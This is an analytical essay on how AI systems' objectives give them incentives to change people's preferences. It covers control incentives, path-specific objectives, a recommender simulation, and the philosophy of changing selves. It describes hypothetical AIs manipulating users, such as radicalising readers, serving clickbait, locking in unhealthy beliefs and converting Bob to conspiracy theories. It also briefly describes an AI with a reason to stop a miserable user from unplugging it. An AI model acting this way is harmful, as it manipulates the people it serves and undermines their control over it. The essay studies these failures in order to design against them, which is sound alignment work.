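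Everitt, Carey and their co-authors accepted that an agent may be able to influence something it has no incentive to control. Carey and colleagues had used the term "control incentive" in 2020, and the 2021 paper changed it to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a subgoal from control as a side effect. The new term makes the claim more accurate, but the path rule still shows only whether changing the person could be one of the agent's subgoals. It doesn't show that the agent will leave her alone, or even that it will behave any differently from an agent trying to change her.

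Carey's thesis describes a related difficulty with Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates a function q(s, d), the reward it expects after taking decision d in state s, and takes the decision with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as the agent, its decision affects the next state, which affects the reward, so it can have an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If we treat only the part that picks the highest q as the agent, its score is just q(s, d), and its effect on the next state becomes a side effect. The program influences the next state just as precisely under either description. A designer who finds no control incentive in a diagram should therefore check whether drawing the agent's boundary elsewhere would reveal one.

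### Path-specific objectives

Charlie's AI would lose its reason to raise his target if its calculations ignored whatever it achieves by changing him. That is what Farquhar and colleagues propose for delicate parts of the world, under the name of path-specific objectives. With Z for the delicate state, they score each action a as

U_{π, Z_ā, a}.

Here π is the policy the agent follows afterwards, and Z_ā is the delicate state as it would develop under a default action ā. In Charlie's case, the AI would work out the results of its persuasion as if his target stayed at two. In that calculation he would still drink one unit, so the AI would gain nothing by persuading him. He would stay thirstier than he wants to be unless the AI found a way to help him that did not depend on changing his target.

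The designer has to supply the values that Z would have taken. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate them under a default policy that the designer trusts. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a rule for how Z usually develops, or hold Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues classify current-reward-function optimisation as an example of holding Z fixed. The substituted value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, because that would restore the causal path the designer wanted to cut.

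A small example in the paper shows how such an agent behaves. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent would have to push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will keep blocking the short way, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

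Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent acts at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then goes for the ice cream, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.43. If pushing carried a penalty of 11 points, the average would be 0.9. They consider this flexibility an advantage in many cases, because the agent responds to the world as it finds it. But if an AI changes a person's preferences by accident, it can still benefit from the change, and its objective gives it no reason to undo the damage.

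Path-specific objectives are also hard to apply outside a simulation. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone cannot establish how much of an action's effect travels by each path. The designer needs further assumptions, a causal diagram and a way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult for something like a belief. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person's life count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

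### Stability and the recommender simulation

Even a perfect path-specific objective removes only the AI's motive to change a person's preferences. Whether that is enough depends on how stable those preferences are. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a state that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet.

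They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already hold them against pressure from many directions, but they don't test this hypothesis. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable, though one bad example is enough to show that it is unstable. For instance, if the content that most interests a user, given their present world-view, would also radicalise them, as with the reader who already likes outrage, then a system that simply serves their interests will radicalise them. They call such effects incentivised side effects and leave them for future work.

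Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment uses a simulated recommender that David Krueger and others published in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the system shows articles to a sample of users and gets one point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often. All users become slightly more interested in the kinds of article they see. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate but loyalty as a fair goal, since a system can earn it by giving good service.

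The recommenders are small neural networks that learn from clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring ones replace the worst, which favours recommenders whose users have become more predictable. To remove this advantage, Farquhar and colleagues changed the selection score. One version calculated the score as if users still had their starting preferences, another as if they had received random recommendations, and another as if their preference for their favourite topic had grown slightly at each step. The runs lasted 2,000 steps, with 100 random seeds.

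All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, though the one based on random recommendations did slightly better. Removing the incentive had little downside in this setting. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, users' loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

But preferences still drifted in every version. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing users the topics they already like. Krueger and his co-authors had proposed a remedy that moves recommenders to a different group of users at every step. It slowed learning at first, so preferences drifted less, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, so preferences drifted more.

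The simulation assumes the link between exposure and interest, so its results can't be used to estimate how fast real people's tastes would drift. They do show that drift can persist as a by-product after the incentive is removed, and that a recommender can cause it just by making good recommendations. Carroll and colleagues cite this simulation to justify their broader definition of influence.

It is also unclear whether the drift harmed the users. Farquhar and colleagues could compare the ice-cream agent's behaviour with a correct score, but they give no such score for the recommender because they do not know how it should treat users' preferences. Carey thinks some drift may be welcome, for example when users discover new interests, and recommends penalising change when the designer wants to resist drift from any source. The simulated users also fare better than Charlie or the burnt-out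 reader, because they come to like whatever the system shows them. The experiment therefore does not test cases where an AI changes people and leaves them unhappy with the result.

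## How later selves end up frustrated or changed

Change and frustration are separate outcomes. The users in the recommender simulation changed without becoming unhappy, whereas Alice would be unhappy with an assistant that did nothing to change her if she relaxed by herself and still couldn't get a pizza. Each case therefore raises the questions of whether the AI moved the person's preferences off their natural path and whether the later self rates its situation badly.

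| | Later self is content | Later self is frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| AI changed the preferences | The reader who already liked outrage posts and comes to like them more | The reader who burns out; Charlie, now anxious about water |
| AI did not change the preferences | Alice, if she stays health-minded | Alice, if she relaxes by herself and the assistant goes on refusing |

An AI that maximises the initial-reward score can leave a person in any of these four positions, because neither answer enters the score.

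### The writer's curse

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked whether a desire still gives someone a reason to act after they lose it. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he is averse to it.

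Under Derek's starting preferences, the best policy is to encourage him at every step, including those at which he dislikes the life he is leading. The later Derek rates each of those steps at −10, so a hundred of them add up to −1,000, but the initial-reward score leaves these ratings out. Under the real-time score, the best policy is to leave him alone.

Derek's aversion is a by-product, since the initial-reward score would be just as high if he became a poet and kept his enthusiasm. Charlie's anxiety, by contrast, is what makes him drink more. Derek's aversion may even lower the score, because a poet who hates poetry is likely to give it up. If so, the AI has a reason to prevent the aversion or, failing that, to keep him writing in spite of it. In the model, the AI can't prevent the aversion, because the same encouragement makes Derek a poet and makes him averse to being one.

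The case shows the second of the score's two omissions, that it gives no value to satisfying the person's later preferences.

An assistant that replans at each step using Derek's current preferences does somewhat better. It encourages him while he is ambitious and stops once he is unhappy. But if his ambition returns when he gives up poetry, the assistant will start encouraging him again.

Ambitious Derek wanted poetry even though he knew it might not make him happy, so his case is harder to judge than one in which the later unhappiness is a surprise.

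### A loss without limit

The −10 could have been any lower number. Carroll and colleagues remark that it is easy to construct examples in which the later self is arbitrarily unhappy with what the AI does for the starting self. Such an example needs only two actions and one change of preferences.

Suppose that at the first of H steps the AI chooses between A and B. The starting preferences rate A at ε, a positive number that can be as small as we like, and B at 0. They also rate every later step at 0. B leaves the person as they are, and they go on rating each step at 0. A turns them into someone who rates each of the remaining H − 1 steps at −K. The totals are

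U_IR(A) = ε and U_IR(B) = 0,

U_RT(A) = ε − K(H − 1) and U_RT(B) = 0.

K does not appear in the first line, so A is the best choice under the initial-reward score however large K is. Under the real-time score, choosing A loses K(H − 1) − ε, which has no upper limit. The change in the person is again a by-product, because the later steps score 0 under the starting preferences whether or not it happens.

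The argument assumes that a larger K makes no difference to anything the starting preferences rate. This assumption can fail if the person acts on their misery, for example by unplugging the assistant. The AI would then have a reason either to avoid A or to choose A and stop the person from leaving.

Real rating scales also have limits. If ratings run from −10 to 10, the later self can lose at most 20 points per step. But the total loss still grows with the number of steps, and a tiny gain for the starting self can still outweigh it in the AI's score. Over a year of daily steps, an action that the starting self rates 0.01 higher on the first day could lower the later self's ratings by 20 points on each of the other 364 days, or 7,280 points in all.

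A more serious worry is that −K may mean little if the two selves use the scale differently. But if we let A lead to whichever outcome the later self ranks last, the AI still chooses A, and we don't need to compare or add the two selves' scores.

### Clickbait

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. The user rates clickbait higher at first, but seeing it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations, and they give lower ratings from then on. The best policy according to the user's starting preferences is to show clickbait at every step.

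In these numbers, which are again invented, the starting user rates clickbait at 6 and news at 5, and the disillusioned user rates clickbait at 1. By the starting preferences, ten clickbait items score 60 and ten news items score 50. By the real-time score, clickbait gets 6 for the first item and 1 for each of the other nine, a total of 15, while news still gets 50.

Designers who use the real-time score can reduce this problem by having the system plan further ahead. Carroll and colleagues find that the best real-time policy then shows news until the last item and saves clickbait for the end, when disillusionment comes too late to lower the score. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Under the initial-reward score, a longer horizon doesn't help, because the disillusioned user's ratings are never counted. With a hundred items instead of ten, clickbait's lead grows from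 10 points to 100.

The disillusionment is a by-product, just as burnout was for the reader of outrage posts. A recommender that could show clickbait without disappointing anyone would get the same score. The omission is the same as in Derek's case.

Unlike Derek, though, the disillusioned user may know more than the starting user did, having learned that the articles are worse than their headlines suggest. Carroll and colleagues also note that existing reward-learning methods may infer from clicks that people "prefer" clickbait. The starting user may never have wanted it in any deeper sense, in which case the initial-reward score preserves a measurement error.

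A designer could then make progress by measuring preferences more accurately, for example by asking users to rate articles after reading them. If the resulting θ₀ favours news, the AI will show news. Better measurement would not help Derek, because he really did want to be a poet.

### Changed but content

According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment*, people who have just made a choice tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An assistant that prompts many small choices might therefore change a person's tastes considerably without leaving them dissatisfied.

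The *Overcooked* kitchen, where each onion moves θ halfway to 1, shows a simple version of this effect. Suppose the human starts at θ = ½, equally fond of onions and plates, and the robot takes over the plates because it is closer to them. After five onions, θ is 63/64, and the human has almost no interest in plates but is content because they handle only onions.

If the human would have stuck with the onions anyway, their new enthusiasm doesn't raise the robot's score, so the change is a by-product. This case shows the first omission but not the second, because the human gets what they now want.

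The same omission can lead an AI to pass up a change that would leave the person content. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to work out. When tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. One nudge energises her, and she then rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Over ten steps, constant nudging totals −1,000 by tired Diana's ratings. Its real-time total is 800, because only the first nudge gets −100. Leaving her alone totals 100 by either score. The trainer that follows her starting preferences therefore leaves her on the couch. Diana doesn't change and isn't frustrated, although energised Diana would have said the trainer should have nudged her.

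A changed person's contentment with the result is not enough to justify the change. Carroll and colleagues gave this example, in which it may seem that the AI should have gone ahead, the same mathematical structure as one in which an AI can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. In that second example, leaving him alone seems clearly right.

An AI can also influence someone by keeping their preferences the same. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained against a frozen model of a client's starting preferences. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. His preferences stay the same, but they would have changed under the inaction policy, so the chatbot has taken him off his natural path. He belongs in the top left of the table, with the people an AI changed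 and left content.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new ratings may not end it, because a locked-in client may endorse the same patterns again. If the chatbot scores well because the client likes its encouraging replies, the lock-in is a by-product. But the robot that blocks its partner from the onions keeps the partner's preferences in place to get more plates delivered.

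### Preferences that drift without the AI

An AI's score can go out of date even if the AI doesn't influence anyone. *Constructive Alignment* cites research on how priorities shift with age, from novelty and social approval in adolescence toward close relationships in older adulthood. Shifts can also happen quickly. In a study reported in *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, they described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again in the next survey.

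For 17.5% of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale within about two weeks. This overstates how often an ordinary event changes an ordinary preference, because participants picked preferences they thought the event might affect. Inconsistent self-ratings may also account for some of the movement.

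Even slow drift adds up over a long deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that a preference has a 5% chance of changing permanently each year. The chance that it is still current after 14 years is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so an AI that still uses the starting preference would more likely than not be acting on an outdated one.

The AI did not cause the change, so the change is neither a by-product nor a means. As in the case where Alice relaxes by herself, this case involves only the second omission.

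Present-day assistants also serve outdated preferences, but usually because they fail to recognize the new ones. Li and colleagues tested models on six-month conversation histories of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The assistant has to infer the new preference and choose the reply that fits it from five options. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies fits the old preference, so it would account for 25% of errors if they were spread evenly. It accounted for a larger share in all 25 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 23.

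The best of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The questions are unusually hard because Li and colleagues kept only those that five models had got wrong without the history. Adding one sentence that stated how the user's preferences had changed raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. Those models had failed to infer the change, but an AI that is certain of θ₀ and scored by it would give the same answer even after being told.

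Better memory helps an assistant only if the assistant's objective uses the person's present preferences. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *HabitusMem* that agents with existing memory systems often act on preferences that no longer hold. Their system writes short records about the user and marks each one as active, superseded or retracted. They define the loss from a poor reply by the user's state at the time of the request, so a superseded preference should lose its influence. An AI scored by θ₀ and given the same records might instead need the superseded ones, since they could show what the user wanted at the start.

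People sometimes need an AI to follow their old preferences. *Constructive Alignment* describes how people plan to wait for a larger reward while both options are far off, then reverse when the smaller one comes within reach. Someone who asks an assistant in January to protect her savings may be glad in December that it ignored her wish to spend them in a shop in June. The initial-reward score handles that lapse well, but it treats the changes in preference that come with growing twenty years older the same way.

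When a person's preferences drift, the AI can also end up influencing them by carrying on as before. In the conspiracy example, if the man starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later loses the belief by chance, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy material, which converts him back. The AI shows him this material because it scores highly by his starting preferences at every step, so even his reconversion is a by-product.

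### What chosen numbers can prove

Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples, so a reader could suspect them of picking ones that make the score fail. They reply that a person asked in each state to rate each possible step could plausibly give these numbers. They also describe the examples as existence proofs, meant to show that each score they compare can fail. A reviewer suggested *Overcooked* as a more realistic setting, but its preference dynamics are also an assumption.

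The objection is weaker than it looks for the initial-reward score, because the most extreme-looking numbers don't affect what the AI does. The assistant would encourage Derek whether his later self rated his life at −1 or −1,000. The real-time score is much more sensitive to the numbers chosen. If relaxed Alice rated each fast-food order at 5 points instead of 10, soothing her would total 40 instead of 85, and the assistant would score higher by holding firm, which totals 50.

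The examples assume that a person's starting preferences favour some action, even slightly, and that this action leads to a later self who dislikes the result. One realistic case is enough to refute the claim that the initial-reward score automatically protects later selves, though a designer could still expect such cases to be rare.

We don't yet know how rare these cases are. Research on choice suggests that many people will come to like what an AI does for them, so people may more often change and be content than end up miserable like Derek. Some human data on drift exists, but the participants in the 13-week study were not living with an AI that held them to their first answers. Carroll and colleagues leave tests with real human data to future work. To measure how often these cases occur, researchers would need to follow people whose assistants keep to an early set of ratings and ask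 them every few months what they think of the results.

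## Whether a later self's frustration should count

The indifference of the initial-reward score is a fault only if a person's later preferences have some claim on an AI that works for them. Someone who thinks they do could argue as follows:

1. How well things go for a person at a given time depends partly on the preferences they have at that time.
2. Later times in a life matter as much as earlier ones.
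3. So a score that gives no weight to later preferences leaves out part of the person's good.

The argument concerns later preferences that go unmet, so it gives no reason to object when an AI changes someone's tastes and then satisfies the new ones. It also does not settle how much later preferences should weigh against the starting ones.

### Living with the result

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) imagines a man called Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park full of thrill rides when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love such a trip now, but he probably won't at ninety. An assistant that scored the trip by his present tastes might well buy it. Yet Erik will be ninety when he goes, and it is hard to see how his enthusiasm today will do him any good then.

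Not everyone thinks that preferences determine what is good for a person. Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain matter, would reject the first premise as worded, but they would still say the score leaves something out, because it ignores a miserable day at ninety unless Erik cared about it at the start. Other philosophers think that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whatever they want, though many of them still give the person's own attitudes a role. According to Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing makes a life better in itself unless the person endorses its value at some level. On his view, someone who cares only about achievement will gain little from family life, even if they would have been better off as a person who valued family.

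Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) defends a strong version of the premise. Suppose someone knows that if they marry they will prefer being single, and that if they stay single they will prefer being married. Bykvist holds that their choice should depend on how they would feel about each life while leading it, and not on how they would have felt about a life they never lead.

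*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) uses the ratings below to show a surprising consequence of the view. A positive rating means the person favours a life, zero that she is indifferent to it, and a negative rating that she dislikes it.

| | Rating of life 1 | Rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist concludes that life 2 is better for her, even though she prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, which seems to make life 1 better for her. He compares the ratings she would give each life while leading it, and ignores those she would give each life while leading the other. She would be indifferent to life 1 while leading it, rating it 0, and glad of life 2 while leading it, rating it 6.

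The ratings follow a similar pattern in Carroll and colleagues' example of the person who always prefers inaction but gives higher ratings once influenced. On Bykvist's view, the influenced life may be better for that person. But his theory is about what is good for someone, not what others may do to them, so it doesn't follow that an AI is allowed to push the person into that life.

Bykvist also considers a view, similar to the initial-reward score, that the preferences people have in the actual world determine how good every alternative life would be for them. He objects that this ignores who they would be in those lives. Their actual preferences would still determine how well they were doing, however much their personality changed.

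However, his argument does not fully cover the cases in this report. To keep the model simple, he assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant throughout each possible life, and he says that the theory does not deal with conflicts between preferences at different times. Alice's change in week six is such a conflict. A natural extension is to let the person living through each stage of a life judge that stage, but this requires a further argument about how to weigh the stages against each other.

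### Past desires and the would-be poet

Parfit (1984) says in *Reasons and Persons* that we should give equal weight to all parts of a person's life when deciding what is in their interests. We may discount a later benefit because it is uncertain, but not because it is far off. Parfit thinks all plausible theories of self-interest agree about this.

Giving equal weight to different times is easier to accept for pains than for desires. If it makes no difference when someone has a desire, then past desires should count as well. Parfit describes a man who, between the ages of 7 and 24, wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted to be one even if he later lost that desire. He no longer wants to write poems, although he thinks poetry is as worthwhile as ever. If his past desire still counts, he has a strong reason to write some, which Parfit says most of us would find hard to believe.

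In another of Parfit's examples, someone pays for fifty years into a fund to save Venice, then stops caring about the city because of a new passion. Since they have only a few years left to live, their present and future desires might count for less than a desire that was so strong for so long. Under a theory that gives all desires equal weight, it would then be irrational for them to stop paying.

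In the writer's curse, an example based on Parfit's poet, Derek's starting preferences are past desires by the time he comes to hate the writer's life. Parfit doubted that past desires should have any weight, but an AI that maximises the initial-reward score gives weight only to those starting preferences.

But if we may ignore past desires because they are past, perhaps we could also ignore future ones because they are not present. Parfit uses this point to attack the theory that it is irrational to do what will be worse for oneself over a whole life. He prefers a rival, the Present-aim Theory, which in its simplest form is the view that people have most reason to do what best fulfils their present desires. Parfit argues that if I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine, I may also be able to ignore, now, desires that are not mine now.

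The Present-aim Theory would allow health-minded Alice to plan her meals without consulting relaxed Alice, but in week seven it would also allow relaxed Alice to ignore health-minded Alice and order a pizza. An AI that follows Alice's current preferences at each step therefore comes closer to the theory than one that keeps to her starting preferences for all ten weeks.

The Present-aim Theory also concerns people's reasons for their own actions, whereas an assistant acts for someone else. Parfit says that when we ask what would be best for another person, we should not favour their present desires. He allows that overriding those desires may still be wrong, because it infringes the person's autonomy. In week seven, an assistant would be overriding relaxed Alice's desires.

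People want some things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes. In Parfit's example, someone wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still want to by then. Many of a person's starting preferences are probably like this. The initial-reward score doesn't depend on what the person wants at the time, so the AI would go on arranging the swim after the person had lost interest, which even the starting self didn't want. Alice's request was different, because she foresaw that she might change and asked the assistant to refuse her anyway.

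The starting self has a better case when a desire rests on an ideal. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he gave those future values equal weight, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks it would be irrational, and perhaps logically impossible, for the young man to weigh equally what he believes is justified and what he believes is worthless.

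Only someone who holds the earlier values can use this reason for discounting the later ones. An assistant that serves the same man for twenty years deals with two selves who each think the other mistaken, and coming first doesn't make the younger self more likely to be right. People may grow wiser with age, or their judgment may decline, as with the poets Parfit mentions who make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. Parfit sees no general reason to think either assumption more likely to be justified.

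### Giving every self a say

Pettigrew proposes counting all of a person's selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a summary of his book, he says he should make such decisions as though he were a collective of selves with different values. In the book, he takes a weighted average of their utilities, the numbers that represent how much each self values an outcome.

One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between a job as a conservation officer and training for the police. At present she values self-direction too much to be happy in the police. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. The police job would then suit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones. Pettigrew gives no figures at this point, so these are invented:

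| | Conservation job | Police job |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri's present values | 6 | 2 |
| The values she would acquire in the police | 3 | 7 |

If she takes the conservation job, her values stay as they are, and both her present and her later self rate it at 6. If she joins the police, her present self rates that at 2 and her later self at 7. With a weight of w on the present self and 1 − w on the later one, the police job scores

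2w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 5w,

which is more than 6 only if w is below one fifth. Bykvist would compare only the 7 and the 6, which is the same as setting w to zero, and would favour the police. The initial-reward score corresponds to w = 1.

Past selves can have weight too. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost the desire and decided to study particle physics. On the same day, a university offers her a place and some friends ask her to join their band. If her past self had enough weight, she would have to join the band, a conclusion as hard to accept as Parfit's about the poet. Giving past selves little or no weight avoids this conclusion. But a designer who then uses the initial-reward score does the opposite, because that score gives all the weight to a past self at every step after the person has changed.

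### Comparing one self's satisfaction with another's

The calculation for Aneri assumes that a 7 from the police officer means more satisfaction than a 6 from the conservation officer. Utilities, as economists usually define them, don't support such comparisons. They represent one set of preferences among options and gambles, and doubling all the numbers represents those preferences equally well. If we double the ratings Aneri would give as a police officer, the police job scores 2w + 14(1 − w) and wins whenever w is below two thirds, even though the doubled ratings represent the same preferences.

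One response, which Pettigrew discusses as the Zero-One Rule, is to put every self on the same scale, with 0 for its worst option and 1 for its best. If the two jobs are Aneri's only options, each self gives 1 to the job it prefers and 0 to the other. The conservation job then scores 1 and the police job 1 − w, so the police job can never win. The rule erases the slight advantage that made the choice difficult. It also treats a self that hardly cares which job it has the same as one that cares desperately.

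Asking people to rate their own satisfaction may not help either. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has a novel in mind. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would fall short of them. Suppose she would have given the book eight out of ten by her old standards but gives it five by her new ones. She may be less satisfied with it, or she may be just as satisfied but rating more strictly.

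Bykvist is less worried about comparing the preferences of different selves. We often say things like "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath", and he thinks such comparisons make sense even if we disagree about how. Favouring one's life also differs in kind from disliking it, so no common scale is needed to compare a self who favours its life with one who dislikes it. To compare two selves who both favour their lives, he would ask how strongly each prefers its life to something it is indifferent to. This requires a common unit for strength of preference, but any other theory that weighs the conflicting preferences of different selves needs one too.

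We can show that Derek's frustration counts against making him a poet if we know just that he dislikes that life and would be at least indifferent to the alternative. But we need a common unit to say how much of the starting Derek's ambition is worth giving up to spare him.

### When the earlier self has signed a document

An advance directive, a document in which people say how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide for themselves, can set an earlier self against a later one. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a sociable woman with dementia who clearly enjoys her life. He held that if she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, her doctors should follow it.

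In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin asks why we respect people's choices even when we think them unwise. One common answer is that people usually know their own interests best. That would give an advance directive little force, because the person who signs it has never lived with dementia. But we also let people smoke when they themselves think it is bad for them, so Dworkin looks for another reason. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Signing a directive is a decision about the shape of one's whole life, so he argues that we should respect it even after the person has lost the capacity to make such decisions.

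Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. He thinks that if the man pleads for a transfusion while competent, even out of weakness, doctors should give it to him. But if an accident has deranged the man, and he pleads for a transfusion that would appall him once he recovered, Dworkin thinks giving it to him would violate his autonomy, because he never changed his mind while he was still in charge of his life. Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences", since a patient's right to autonomy can require doctors to refuse life-prolonging care that the patient begs for. He allows that doctors may have other reasons to provide it.

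This is a powerful defence of an earlier self, but it gives little support to the initial-reward score. Relaxed Alice is a competent adult, like the Witness who changes his mind before the accident, and Dworkin would let her new decision stand. The same goes for Derek when he wants to give up poetry. Dworkin also requires an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind, and says it is not enough that a choice would fit the patient's former habits. Alice's request to her assistant may have been such a decision, but preferences that a reward-learning method infers from someone's ratings are not.

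Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, sides with the patient who now exists. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death when people with dementia can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would harm their well-being, and that many people who become disabled adjust and enjoy their lives more than others expect. Patients may also have forgotten the values behind their directives and now express different preferences. She wants doctors and families to examine how each option would affect the patient and to reject those that would be painful or distressing.

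Dresser also has an objection that would apply even to a directive written with perfect information about dementia. In an earlier article that Franklin-Hall quotes, Dresser says that patients' interests depend on their present physical and mental capacities. She calls it nonsense to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments.

Franklin-Hall disagrees. He describes Mr. Amato, a man with Alzheimer's disease who is reasonably content in a care home, where he often walks around half-dressed. Mr. Amato used to think that propriety and privacy were essential to a dignified life. Franklin-Hall's test is whether Mr. Amato can still understand what he used to value and why. If he can, he has revised his view, and the old one no longer counts. Otherwise, the old value remains his last authentic judgment and still bears on his interests, alongside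 the simpler things he cares about now.

Franklin-Hall and Dworkin both give an earlier self some authority because the later self can no longer reconsider. *Advance decisions in dementia* gives more weight to the present patient, arguing that people with dementia keep some right to make their own choices because choosing gives them a sense of liberty.

Dworkin's argument also assumes that the patient is still the same person, and he concedes that many of his conclusions fail otherwise. If someone had changed so much that they counted as a different person, the starting self would have less authority over them, and an AI that ignored their frustration would be ignoring a different person's suffering.

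### Commitments, pressure and adaptation

People sometimes have good reason to bind their later selves. In an example from Pettigrew, Fernando can sign up to have 10% of his pension payments go to effective charities after he retires. The decision is irreversible, and he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. If later preferences always prevailed, such commitments would be worthless. People can also say what they want now, whereas an AI acting for their later selves has to forecast what they will want, and it could use such a forecast to overrule almost any present request.

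But Fernando chose to bind himself on one matter, while under the initial-reward score people are bound by everything they preferred at the start, whether or not they meant to commit themselves. Forecasting later preferences also becomes less of a problem over time, because by week seven relaxed Alice can say what she wants.

The worry that later preferences may be the product of pressure is harder to answer. Bykvist notes that many theories count only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, which would exclude some that an AI has produced by manipulation. Philosophers raise a related problem about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A person who has learned to expect very little may be content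 with it, but we may doubt that this makes their situation good.

Starting preferences can have the same defects, since earlier experiences shaped them too. The therapy client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start may have learned them from someone who treated him badly. Adaptation is also not always suspect. The people who adjust to a disability in Dresser's account may have discovered they can live well with it. One way to distinguish them from the fox is to ask whether they would still be content if the alternative became available, though someone with advanced dementia may be unable to answer.

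Adaptation also gives us more reason to doubt a later self's contentment than its frustration. We distrust adaptive preferences because they can make people satisfied with too little, and that worry doesn't apply to someone who is frustrated. Charlie's higher drinking target came from an AI that made him anxious about dehydration, so a designer might reasonably refuse to reward the AI for helping him reach it. But his continuing anxiety is bad for him on almost any view of well-being, wherever the target came from.

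## Rewarding the AI for satisfying later selves

If a later self's frustration should count for something, the simplest repair is to give it a weight. A mixed score adds the real-time score to the initial-reward score after multiplying it by λ, a number the designer chooses:

U_mix = U_IR + λ U_RT = Σ [R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + λ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

At λ = 0, this is the initial-reward score. At λ = 0.5, the starting self's rating of each step counts twice as much as the rating by the self living through it.

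The added term does limit the harm to later selves. An AI that maximises the mixed score picks a policy that scores at least as high as any alternative. If that policy does worse than the alternative by the real-time score, the starting self must gain enough to make up for it:

loss in U_RT ≤ (gain in U_IR) / λ.

With λ at 0.5, the AI will give up at most two points of the real-time score for each point the starting self gains. The initial-reward score alone sets no such limit. Suppose each step of a poet's life is worth +5 to the starting self of Derek, the would-be poet, and −10 to the Derek who lives it, while any other life is worth 0 to both. A step of poetry adds 5 − 10λ to the mixed score, so the AI leaves him alone once λ is above 0.5. In the earlier clickbait example, any λ above 0.25 makes the recommender show news until the last item.

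Conversely, the same inequality allows the starting self to lose up to λ times whatever the real-time score gains, and the AI can raise that score by changing the person.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The mixed score uses θₜ, the person's preferences at each step, so it restores the path from the AI's actions through later preferences to the score. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, whom an AI can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and leaving him alone restores his natural views. He rates the two actions as follows:

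| | Being left alone | Being shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts out natural. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H by both scores. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100H by the initial-reward score. By the real-time score it earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each of the others, or 100H − 200 in all. Influence therefore has the higher mixed score when

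−100H + λ(100H − 200) > 10H(1 + λ),

which, for three steps or more, means that

λ > 110H / (90H − 200).

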